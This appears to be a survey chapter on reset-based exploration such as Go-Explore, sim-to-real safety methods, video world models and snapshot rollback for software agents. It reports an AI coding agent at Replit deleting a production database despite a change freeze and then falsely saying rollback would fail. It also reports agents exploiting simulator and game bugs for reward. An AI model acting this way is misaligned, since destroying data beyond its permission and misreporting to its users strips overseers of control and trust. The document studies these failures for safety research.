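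Derailment happens when an agent tries to return to a promising state and its own exploratory actions throw it off course. If 5% of its actions are random and the route takes 100 exact steps, it will complete the route without a random action only 0.6% of the time.

The archive prevents detachment because it keeps the entry for the edge of the western maze however long the agent spends elsewhere. Restoring prevents derailment because the agent returns to that edge without taking any steps and starts acting randomly only once it is there.

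The team also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind doors. A comparison agent that received the 1/√N bonus for rarely visited states never completed the task in two billion frames. It gripped the object at some point in all 20 of the runs that the researchers analysed, but in 18 of them it gripped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, which suggests derailment. Go-Explore found a successful trajectory in every run, and its second phase turned 198 of 200 trajectories into reliable policies.

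### Scores with and without knowledge of the game

The researchers also tried cells that used simple knowledge of the game. For Montezuma's Revenge, a cell recorded the character's position, the room, the level and the keys the character held. For Pitfall, it recorded the position and the room. The final network still received only the screen as input. The table gives average scores in games with randomness.

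| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agents | about 11,500 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Go-Explore, 2019, no game knowledge | 43,763 | no reward found |
| Go-Explore, 2019, with game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, 2021, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, 2021, learned return, with game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Game knowledge mattered most in Pitfall, where different places can look the same on the screen. The 2019 search reached all 255 rooms with this knowledge, but without it reached only 22 and found no reward. The 2021 version narrowed this gap by adjusting the size and shading of the shrunken image during the search.

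Most earlier agents had to cope with randomness throughout training, while Go-Explore searched a deterministic game and met randomness only in the second phase, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. *Go-Explore* argues that a deterministic search is legitimate when only the finished policy has to be reliable.

The search also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. A certain sequence of actions keeps the player in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points go on appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level without game knowledge, the highest-scoring trajectory exploited this bug. The researchers removed such trajectories before the second phase. Even an exact copy of a program's state can therefore lead an agent to behaviour its designers don't want if the program has a bug.

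### Restoring a state or walking back to it

An agent can also return to a cell by replaying the stored actions, provided the environment is deterministic. In the Atari games, restoring the saved state instead cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten. *TopoExplore* (2026), which extends Go-Explore by giving extra weight to cells around unvisited gaps in the explored area, notes that replaying also uses up steps the agent could spend exploring. If the environment forces a restart every 100 steps and a cell is 80 steps away, only 20 steps remain for exploring. On an open grid, an agent that replays under this limit can never discover more than 20,201 cells.

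The 2021 version with a learned return doesn't need saved states or a deterministic game. A network learns to follow the stored route from cell to cell and receives a reward for each cell it reaches. Its scores were well below those of the 2019 version with game knowledge, but far above those of the earlier agents. After the return, the agent discovered about four times as many cells when the network chose the exploratory actions as when they were chosen at random.

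This version still relied on restarts. The agent played in episodes, and an episode ended early if the agent made no progress for a long time, possibly because it was stuck. A real robot in that position would need a person to rescue it.

### Language models as guides

Go-Explore's rules for choosing cells and judging novelty took manual work for each game. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses GPT-4 for these decisions instead. GPT-4 picks the most promising state in the archive, and the simulator restores it, as in Go-Explore. GPT-4 then chooses actions from there and decides whether each new state is interesting enough to keep. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the method solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations. On average it was 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end before trying another.

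*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) applied the idea to text adventure games such as Zork1, whose vocabulary allows about 160 trillion commands at each step. Its agent, GLoW, returns to a state by replaying stored actions, makes several attempts from there and has a language model compare them. If one attempt reaches a cellar and fails against a troll because the player has no sword, the comparison can show that picking up the sword was worthwhile although it earned no points. GLoW used 1,000 interactions per game and scored about as well as the best reinforcement learning methods, which needed 100 to 800 times as many.

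### What resets make learnable

Theorists say an agent has local simulator access when it can reset the environment to any state it has already visited and continue from there. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, compare this to using save files in a video game. They study problems in which the value of each action is a weighted sum of d known features and the best action is always better than the others by a clear margin. In the hardest of these problems, an agent that starts every episode from the beginning needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d or the episode length H, whichever is smaller. If the agent can revisit states, the number grows only polynomially with d, H and the inverse of the margin.

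Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend such results to functions as flexible as neural networks. They make two main assumptions. The first, called realizability, is that the agent's set of candidate value functions, Q, contains the true optimal one. The second is coverability, which limits how many very different situations an agent's policies can lead to. It requires some distribution over states and actions such that no policy reaches any of them more than C times as often as that distribution does. Their algorithm, SimGolf, then comes within ε of the best possible return, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of episodes of order

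H⁵C² log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴,

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies this by 16 and doubling H multiplies it by 32, but the total number of states does not appear.

Resets help an agent tell a wrong estimate from an unlucky outcome. A correct value function equals the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Suppose a nudge sends a ball to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1 with equal probability, so the nudge is worth 0.5. After a single nudge, even this correct estimate has a squared error of 0.25, and the agent cannot tell whether the estimate was wrong. If the agent restores the state and repeats the nudge 100 times, the squared error of the correct estimate against the average outcome falls to about 0.0025. Earlier algorithms without resets avoided this problem by making a much stronger assumption about the candidate value functions.

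Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that realizability and coverability are not enough without resets. SimGolf takes too much computing time to be practical, so they also offer a faster algorithm that needs stronger assumptions. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) shows that resets can also reduce computation. In environments where a few underlying situations produce many different images, an agent with resets only has to solve prediction problems about single images, rather than the harder problems about pairs of images that it would have to solve without resets.

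Resets do not make every problem tractable. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that an agent that searches through a set of policies, without candidate value functions, can still need an impractical number of samples, even if the set contains the best policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can start from a well-spread selection of states they are given.

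All these theorems measure efficiency in samples or episodes. An episode that ends with a broken glass counts the same as one that ends well, so proving that an agent learns efficiently doesn't limit how much it breaks while learning.

### Why free resets teach no caution

Although the search itself is harmless, the trajectory it finds may pass through states that nobody could undo in reality.

Go-Explore gives the agent no reason to avoid actions that kill it or break things. If an action ends the episode, the algorithm discards it because it leads to no new cell, so the archive contains no record of what killed the agent. Breakage that does not end the episode can even count as progress. For example, a floor covered in shards may look different enough from a clean one that the algorithm stores it as a new cell and later explores from it.

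Restoring a saved state also removes an accidental deterrent to dying, which is being sent back to the familiar opening screen. A Go-Explore agent that dies can instead start its next attempt at the edge of the unexplored area.

*Go-Explore* describes another danger, the busy-highway problem. A robot can run across a road or take a longer route over a bridge. Suppose the road has ten lanes and the robot has an even chance of surviving each one. It would cross all ten alive about once in 1,024 attempts. If the simulator saves the robot's progress after every lane, the robot needs only 20 single-lane attempts on average to get across. The archive then replaces the bridge route with the shorter one across the road, and the saved trajectory doesn't show how lucky the crossing was.

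Guidance from a language model doesn't necessarily keep an agent from taking steps it can't undo. In the prompts they print, Lu and colleagues ask the model which states are promising or interestingly new, but not whether the agent could get back. GLoW ranks each attempt by the highest score it reached at any point, so dying after earning 40 points doesn't lower an attempt's rank.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens when resets are unavailable. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm moved an object on a table, and the researchers gradually moved the goal closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With resets, it stayed at zero. When they added a shelf just below the edge to catch falling objects, the agents without resets never got stuck, although objects left the table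 just as often.

The shelf changed how much harm a fall did but not how often falls happened, and a reset can do the same for accidents in a simulator. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a glass at each step and restarts every 100 steps, it breaks one in about 9.5% of its episodes. Over 100 episodes it breaks about ten glasses, and the simulator restores them all.

An agent can still learn caution in a resettable simulator if harm costs it reward. In the robot-arm task, Go-Explore's designers subtracted a point whenever the agent took the object back out of the shelf. However, such penalties can hinder exploration. *Go-Explore* gives the example of a robot that searches for disaster survivors and loses reward for damaging itself. At first it is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone, so it may learn not to explore. Designers could leave the penalty out of the first phase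 and add it in the second, but the second phase would then start from trajectories found without it.

### What robustification repairs

The second phase removes a policy's dependence on exact timing. The randomness differs in every episode, so a dash across the highway that succeeded by luck stops working, and a policy that keeps attempting it scores badly. Training can also remove detours, and the final policy can outperform the recordings it started from.

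Training on recordings does not always succeed. With a single recording from Montezuma's Revenge, only 40% of attempts worked, while all five attempts with ten recordings did. Training on the full-length Pitfall trajectories failed, so the researchers had to shorten them. In the highway case, the second phase can fall back on the bridge only if some recording includes it. The learned-return version avoids this problem earlier, because it has to cross the road again each time it explores from the other side.

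Randomness doesn't prevent harm that happens reliably. Suppose the household robot's shortest route to a plate sweeps the glass off the shelf. The glass falls whether the robot moves slightly early or slightly late, so the robot can still learn that route unless the reward penalizes breakage. Random timing also doesn't correct a mistake in the simulator's rules, such as the treasure-room bug, or close the reality gap between a simulated arm and a physical one.

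A policy can also pass a safety test by a narrow margin. One task in Shaik and Venkataraman's benchmark has a zone whose pull is too strong for a slow agent to escape. MoReFree, an agent that plans with a learned world model, got caught there while exploring but eventually learned to cross the zone at high speed, and its final policy was never trapped. A real machine that lost a little speed inside such a zone could be trapped permanently.

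### Using resets to detect irreversible actions

Restoring states can also help teach agents caution. Shaik and Venkataraman use it to check whether an agent can recover from a given state. Their program saves the state, tries to get back to the usual starting conditions, records whether it succeeded and then restores the state. They labelled 44.9 million simulated transitions this way, 28.3% of them as irreversible failures. The labels can be wrong, because a failed search doesn't prove that no way back exists. Such errors make an agent too cautious.

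Methods for real robots have to get such information in other ways. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting conditions and treats a state as irreversible if that policy fails a set number of times. The robot then needs an outside reset, so it discovers some irreversible states only by entering them. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent asks for help when it thinks it may be stuck, and a person resets the environment and labels which recent states were reversible. The agent then gives each step in an irreversible state a reward slightly below the lowest normal reward. With normal rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of −0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, entering such a state is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10, which is worse than anything that can happen in a reversible state.

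Labels from a simulator could supply the same penalty without anyone rescuing a robot. Researchers could also use them to train a warning system. Shaik and Venkataraman built one that intervenes before an irreversible failure. It accurately predicted which states were recoverable, but its interventions worked mainly when the agent could still physically steer away.

However, if the simulator doesn't model breakage, the robot can pick the fallen glass up from the floor and put it back on the shelf, so the program will label the push as reversible.

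## Carrying simulated exploration over to physical machines

A policy trained in a hand-built simulator still has to work on a real machine. The household robot may have pushed thousands of glasses along a simulated shelf and learned how hard it can push before one falls. If the real shelf is slightly more slippery, the same push sends a glass over the edge, and nobody can reload the earlier state. Such failures come from the reality gap, the mismatch between the simulator and the physical world.

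### Where the gap comes from

*Physical AI* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into four parts. In a dynamics gap, the simulator computes the wrong next state because a parameter such as friction is wrong or a mechanism is missing. In an observation gap, the simulated sensors differ from the real ones. Real depth cameras, for example, lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces such as a drinking glass. In a distribution gap, training leaves out objects, starting positions or tasks that the robot later meets. It often leaves out people, so a robot that practised in an empty simulated kitchen has no experience of a child reaching for a glass. In an objective gap, the simulator counts something as a success that would fail in reality, such as a part that reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture.

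Delay and hidden properties make these differences harder to remove. In *Physical AI*, a different survey with the same main title, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot's surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes. A target that was correct when the camera took its picture can be out of date by the time the arm moves. An image can also show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. A small push would reveal how the object responds to force, but the robot would have to run that experiment on the real object.

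According to the first survey, feedback amplifies any kind of gap. A small error leaves the robot in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next action is a little less suitable, and the errors can build up.

### Agents that exploit the simulator

A policy search can find bugs in a hand-written physics engine just as it finds errors in a learned model. *AI Finds A Way* describes a game of hide-and-seek in which two teams of agents could move boxes, ramps and walls. At first the playing area had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to climb onto a box from a ramp and "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. The hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle forced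 it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

In another case from the same collection, researchers wanted a simulated humanoid to find many different ways of walking, which they classified by how long each foot touched the ground. They had removed the usual rule that saves computing time by ending an attempt when the torso drops too low. They assumed that at least one foot would have to touch the ground, but the humanoid fell over immediately and slid along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The usual rule would have ended the attempt before this solution could be found.

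In the third case, a reinforcement learning controller ran on a real machine, a Swiss experimental fusion reactor, and kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists feared that something would break and asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team retrained the controller without access to those coils. The controller's objective did not penalize strain, so simulating the plasma more accurately would not have prevented the problem.

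### Why averaging over simulators can hide danger

The standard way to handle an uncertain parameter is domain randomisation, which means training in many simulators with different physical settings. Shelf friction and the weight of a glass might vary between copies of the household robot's kitchen. A policy that relies on one exact value will fail in many copies, so training favours behaviour that works across the range.

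Standard domain randomisation maximises the average reward across simulators, and a safety version also keeps the average cost within a budget. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 0.5 in nine simulators and 5 in a tenth, where the shelf is slippery. The average is 0.95, which meets a budget of 1. If the real shelf resembles the one in the tenth simulator, the real expected cost is about five times the budget.

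*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of another problem besides averaging, in which every simulator is close to reality and the resulting policy is still unsafe. An agent chooses once between a bold action and a cautious one. Either action may lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that brings neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the first state brings a total discounted cost of 9. The table uses one of the error sizes that the example allows.

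| Action | Chance of the costly state in every simulator | Simulated cost | Real chance | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 4.95 |

With a budget of 4.95, the bold action is just within budget in simulation, and the agent takes it because it brings more reward. In reality, only the cautious action is within budget. Adding more simulators would not help if they all contained the same error.

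### How SPiDR bounds the real cost

SPiDR, which supplied the cautious starting policies for SOOPER's experiments, adds a margin for the difference between simulation and reality. Three of its designers also worked on ActSafe. They prove that, for any policy π,

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × D(π).

C_real is the policy's expected total cost on the real system, and C_sim is its expected cost averaged over the randomised simulators. D is the average mismatch between simulated and real next states over the situations the policy visits in simulation. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

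The proof measures mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one prediction into the other. If a cup always stops at 10 centimetres in the simulator and at 12 in reality, the distance is 2 centimetres.

Suppose γ is 0.9, L is 1 and the average mismatch is 0.02. An error of 0.02 in one step can change the cost that follows by at most 0.02. Adding up the discounted effects of every step gives

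0.9 × 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.18.

A policy with a simulated cost of 0.90 could therefore have a real cost of up to 1.08, so the bound does not guarantee that it stays within a budget of 1. The policy may still be safe, but the bound guarantees this only if the simulated cost is 0.82 or less. With γ = 0.99, the same mismatch could add as much as 1.98, almost twice the budget. Looking further ahead requires a more accurate simulator, as with the safe horizon for learned models.

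The edge of the shelf is a problem here, as it was for ActSafe, because it makes L large and the bound applies the steepest slope everywhere.

### Charging for disagreement among simulators

Nobody can compute the mismatch directly, because the real dynamics are unknown. SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement among randomised simulators. If n simulators start from the same state s and action a, and simulator i predicts the next state sᵢ, the disagreement is

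v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ),

where j runs over the components of the state, such as the position and speed of each joint. During training, the agent pays the ordinary cost plus λv(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose four simulators predict that a nudged cup will stop at 10, 10, 11 and 11 centimetres, and that a nudged glass will stop at 10, 12, 14 and 16. The variances are 0.25 and 5. Multiplied by λ = 0.02, they add 0.005 to the cost of nudging the cup and 0.10 to the cost of nudging the glass. The disagreement about the glass, which Plan2Explore would reward, therefore uses up part of SPiDR's safety budget.

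The training procedure changes domain randomisation only slightly.

1. It draws many random settings, each of which defines a simulator in which the policy will act. It also draws a group of n companion simulators for each one.
2. The policy picks an action, and the main simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Each companion simulator computes its own next state from the same starting state and action.
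4. The program calculates the variance of the companions' predictions, multiplies it by λ and adds the result to the cost.
5. The episode continues from the main simulator's next state.
6. A standard learning algorithm maximises the average reward while keeping the average penalised cost within the budget. One such algorithm, CRPO, updates the policy to lower its cost whenever the estimate exceeds the budget, and to raise its reward otherwise.

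Step 3 depends on being able to load any state into a simulator, as Go-Explore does when it returns to a saved cell.

The safety theorem follows from the bound. If the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term everywhere, the penalised cost in simulation is at least as large as the real cost. Any policy that keeps the penalised cost within the budget therefore keeps the real cost within it, from its first run on the real system. The theorem does not guarantee a good reward, and the penalty can rule out behaviour that is safe on the real system but uncertain in simulation. If no policy meets the penalised budget, the designers have to improve the simulator or learn cautiously on the real system. For cautious learning, As and colleagues point to ActSafe.

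### Tests on a car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies for two physical robots entirely in simulation. One was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint came too close to its limit, because excessive joint motion can make the legs collide, causing falls or serious damage.

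In five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget. Policies from plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots. The car's performance also suffered under those policies because they often overshot the goal, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot, and SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier method for safe transfer, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, although As and colleagues note that it trained in a single simulator and might do better with domain randomisation.

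A simpler remedy for the real car was to train with a smaller cost budget than the one it had to meet. The car's costs fell but stayed above the limit. Even with a training budget of zero, the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that met it. A smaller budget also requires equal caution everywhere, even where the simulators are accurate.

In six further tests, a second simulator stood in for reality. The tasks included walking, running, balancing a pole and steering among hazards. SPiDR met the budget in all six, while plain domain randomisation and training in a single simulator did not meet it in any. In the car task, where only the test simulator included the forces between tyres and ground, SPiDR was the only method that met the budget. In a separate test on that task, plain domain randomisation remained unsafe even with the range of its throttle setting widened from 0.4–0.6 to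 0.1–0.9.

The method takes little compute. On the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of companion simulators, eight were enough to keep the cost within the budget, and using up to 32 barely lengthened training.

### The assumption that reality lies near the simulators

The theorem needs a penalty that really does cover the mismatch, and disagreement among simulators does not reveal by itself how far they all are from reality. As and colleagues therefore assume that the real dynamics lie within a distance ε of the average over the randomised family. Under that assumption and some others, they prove that, with high probability, the worst mismatch is at most

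C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where the C terms do not depend on the disagreement. More companion simulators shrink the last two terms but leave C₂ε alone. The program charges only for v, so λ has to be large enough to make up for the rest. The proof also assumes that the predictions always show some minimum spread, since identical predictions would produce no penalty.

Their measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if something can happen in reality that has zero probability in the simulators. If glasses break in the real kitchen but none of the simulators models fracture, no finite ε satisfies the assumption, however widely the designers vary friction and weight. The penalty for pushing the glass could then be close to zero, as it could with learned models that share a mistake.

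The experiments show that the method can tolerate some departures from the family. In several tests between simulators, the researchers changed a property that had stayed fixed during training, such as friction or torso length. The car's missing tyre forces were a larger departure. These results are encouraging, but they cover particular errors whose effects the penalty happened to outweigh, and in the humanoid task the margin was close to zero.

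Choosing λ also reintroduces trials on the real robot. To set it, As and colleagues first pick a range in which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start with the largest value on the robot and lower it until the measured cost comes close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, every step can stay within the budget. But designers have to judge that from their knowledge of the simulator, and the later trials deliberately test less cautious policies.

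### Transferring the exploration instead of the solution

A simulator that is too inaccurate to produce a working policy may still be good enough to train a robot to gather useful data. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe that exploring often takes less precision than succeeding at the task. For example, training a robot to push a puck to an exact spot requires accurate friction in the simulator, but a rough guess is enough if the robot only has to hit the puck in various ways to find out how it slides.

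The formal analysis uses episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The simulator's error, ε_sim, is its largest one-step error in probability, the same measure that determines the safe horizon of a learned model. By the simulation lemma, an established result, the best policy in the simulator loses at most 2H²ε_sim of return in reality. With an error of 0.001, the maximum loss is 0.2 out of a possible return of 10 for ten steps, and 5 out of 50 for 50 steps.

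Improving on the transferred policy can be very slow. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct problems in which a robot that follows the simulator's best policy, with occasional random actions, needs on the order of 2ᴴ real episodes of H steps each to get substantially closer to the optimum than the simulator's error allows. Their method avoids this exponential growth.

1. In the simulator, the agent learns a set of policies that together reach every kind of situation the simulator contains.
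2. On the real system, it follows one of these policies up to some step and acts at random for the rest of the episode.
3. It uses the recordings to estimate the value of each action in reality, which gives it a new policy.
4. It tests the new policy and the simulator's best policy on the real system and keeps the better one.

The random actions are essential. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that exploration policies can cover the simulator perfectly and still miss the situations the robot needs in reality, however long it runs them. If the simulator is accurate enough, though, these policies bring the robot within a few steps of those situations, and random actions can cover the remaining steps.

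The theorem applies to environments whose transition probabilities depend on d underlying features. It requires

ε_sim ≤ λ_min / (64dHA³),

where A is the number of available actions and λ_min measures how easily the simulator's policies can reach the feature that is hardest to reach. The number of real episodes that suffices is then of order

(d²H¹⁶ / ε⁸) × log(H|F| / δ),

where ε is the acceptable loss of return, δ is the chance of failure and |F| is the number of candidate value functions. The accuracy condition doesn't depend on ε, so a fixed, imperfect simulator can help the robot get as close to the best policy as it likes.

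Both requirements are hard to meet in practice. With two features, two actions and ten steps, λ_min is at most 0.5, so the simulator's probabilities can be off by no more than about one in 20,000. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the number of episodes in the bound by 65,536. The theorem shows that a simulator can turn exponential growth into polynomial growth, but it can't be used to estimate how many trials a real robot needs.

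The robot test is more encouraging. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained several policies in simulation for a Franka robot arm that had to push a puck. They rewarded each policy for doing the task and for behaving recognisably differently from the others. The arm then learned from the data these policies collected on the real robot. It solved the task in all six trials, compared with none of six for standard transfer from the simulator. The method could also use curiosity, since the researchers list rewards for prediction error among the ways to train the exploration policies.

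This approach gives up much of the protection that confinement was meant to provide. The physical robot explores again, partly by taking random actions, and neither the theorem nor the algorithm includes a safety cost. The analysis also assumes that each episode ends with a reset, which is practical for a puck that a person can put back on a table. With this approach, the household robot would start at the real shelf with a set of policies for interacting with glasses, then take random actions there. As and colleagues suggest combining policies from a simulator with safe exploration on the real system, and SOOPER has since done this within a cost budget.

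### Rehearsing failure in video models

One recent way to find out how a policy will fail before running it on a robot is to test it in a learned video model, which predicts what the camera will show after each action. Another program then assesses from the generated video whether the robot succeeded. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model closely reproduced the movements of robot arms and preserved the ranking of different policies, but that realistic interaction with objects remained difficult.

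Newer systems rank policies very well. *RoboWorld* (2026) replayed the tests from RoboArena, a real robot competition, inside a video model. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched the real one and took the equivalent of 100 hours on a single high-end processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six policies from the same competition, each in 90 sessions. The correlation was 0.983, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

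Predicted failure rates can be wrong even when predicted and real success rates are highly correlated. If three policies succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of real attempts and a model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is exactly 1, but the worst policy's predicted failure rate is 40% instead of 70%. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, though the predictions help to rank policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the policies' risk profile among the things an evaluation should preserve, but its main measure is again the correlation between success rates.

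*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether video models predict how and when a robot fails. The benchmark includes 400 runs of a real humanoid robot, but its main results compare seven video models with a conventional simulator, RoboTwin. Five policies each attempted 20 two-armed tasks 50 times in RoboTwin, and the researchers repeated the attempts in the video models. They also reran the policies in RoboTwin to see how much the results varied by chance.

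| Measure | Seven video models | RoboTwin, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between policies' success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation between the stages at which policies fail | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |
| Share of cases in which the model identified the harder of two object angles | 26% to 59% | 95% |

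The models often show a policy failing at the wrong step of a task. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of its attempts in RoboTwin and failed to place a block in 16%. In video from a model called DreamDojo, those rates were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on the video would have worked on placing blocks instead of grasping them.

These success-rate correlations are far below 0.983, but the two tests differ. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* gave its model the policy's sequence of actions for each session. In WorldFailBench, the policy reacted to the generated images, so an error in the video could change the policy's next action. Three of the five policies were also versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data, which makes them harder to tell apart, although their ranking was consistent across repeated runs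 in RoboTwin.

The most direct test of safety used small changes in a scene. Zhang and colleagues looked for 60 pairs of similar conditions in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all pairs and models, 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change.

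That figure is partly a result of the researchers selecting only pairs with large changes. Even a model that guessed at random would understate most of these changes, and the test could not measure how often a model predicts a drop that does not happen. For someone deciding whether to deploy a robot, though, missing a real drop is more dangerous than predicting a false one.

A curious agent would be even harder to check this way. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an artefact of the model. An agent rewarded for disagreement seeks out new states by design, and no earlier policy would have tried the household robot's push against the glass.

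## Snapshots and rollback for software agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted the live database of SaaStr, the community for software businesses that he founded. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent did this despite a freeze on all changes to the live system, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrote, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data manually.

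According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live (production) database while it was still developing the app. It ran the destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the company had begun automatically separating development and production databases to prevent such deletions "categorically".

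According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one, which it reads through a read-only copy. When a developer publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes, such as a new column, to the production database. It flags any change that could remove data and waits for the developer's approval.

Separate databases keep an agent's mistakes inside a copy, and snapshots let people or programs undo them there.

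### Why deleting part of a conversation is not enough

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a sandbox executes it, and the output goes into a conversation that the model reads before writing the next command. The first approach to a hard task often fails, so developers have agents try several. In best-of-N sampling, the agent makes N attempts from the same starting point and keeps the best result. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. In tree search, the agent returns to a promising intermediate point and tries another approach from there, much as Go-Explore does with saved game states.

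Undoing a step is easy in a text puzzle because the conversation contains the puzzle's whole state. A program can delete the last few lines and let the model continue. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that a coding agent also changes a real operating system, through commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, and `pip install`, which adds software. If the agent deletes a settings file and the program then cuts that command from the conversation, the file is still missing and the model has no record of the deletion. Its next plan may therefore depend on the missing file.

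### Restoring files and processes together

A sandbox's state includes the files on its disk and its processes, which are running programs with their own data in memory. Some agent systems reset only the files, for example with the version-control program Git, and leave the processes running.

Suppose an agent is working on an online shop whose server reads prices from `old.csv`. The system takes a snapshot of the files. The agent creates `new.csv` and switches the running server to it, but the prices turn out wrong, so the system restores the files. This removes `new.csv`, but the server still has that name in memory. The next customer request produces a "file not found" error that neither version of the shop would have produced. The agent may then spend its next steps looking for a bug that the rollback created.

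Restoring only the process causes the opposite mismatch. The server's memory goes back to an earlier point, but the files still contain later edits.

One way to roll back an agent is to restore the original files, restart everything and repeat every earlier command. Dong and colleagues found that this took 14.2 seconds per restore on average. Repeating commands took 51% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its data took 45%, and copying files took only 4%. Another way is to save an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This captures files and processes together, but also saves a lot of unchanged data.

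### How DeltaBox saves only the changes

Dong and colleagues measured how much changes between snapshots while an agent searches for a fix for a software bug. On average, each step of the search changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their sandbox, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes, in four steps.

1. It waits until the agent has finished an action, so that no file is half-written.
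2. It freezes the files. DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers, and programs can write only to the top one. It makes that layer read-only and puts an empty layer above it. If the agent later edits an old file, the edit goes into the new layer and the frozen version stays as it was.
3. It copies the process. An operating-system function called fork creates a duplicate, which DeltaBox pauses and keeps as a template. The template and the running process share memory until one of them changes something, so the copy takes little time or space. DeltaBox also writes the changes in memory to disk in the background, in case it later has to discard the template.
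4. It registers the frozen files and the template as a pair. A crash before this step leaves no usable half of a snapshot.

To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches back to the frozen layers with a new empty layer on top, and forks the template. The new process receives no commands until its files are in place. Switching layers takes 0.19 milliseconds, however far back the snapshot is.

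The researchers compared DeltaBox with two systems that save whole virtual machines. The tests used bug-repair tasks from open-source Python projects.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

An average search saved about 26 snapshots and restored about 28. At these speeds, E2B and CubeSandbox would each spend about 40 seconds on this. DeltaBox would delay the agent by about a twentieth of a second, because it saves each snapshot while the agent waits for the language model's next answer. Saving and restoring took up 39–51% of the run time with the other systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

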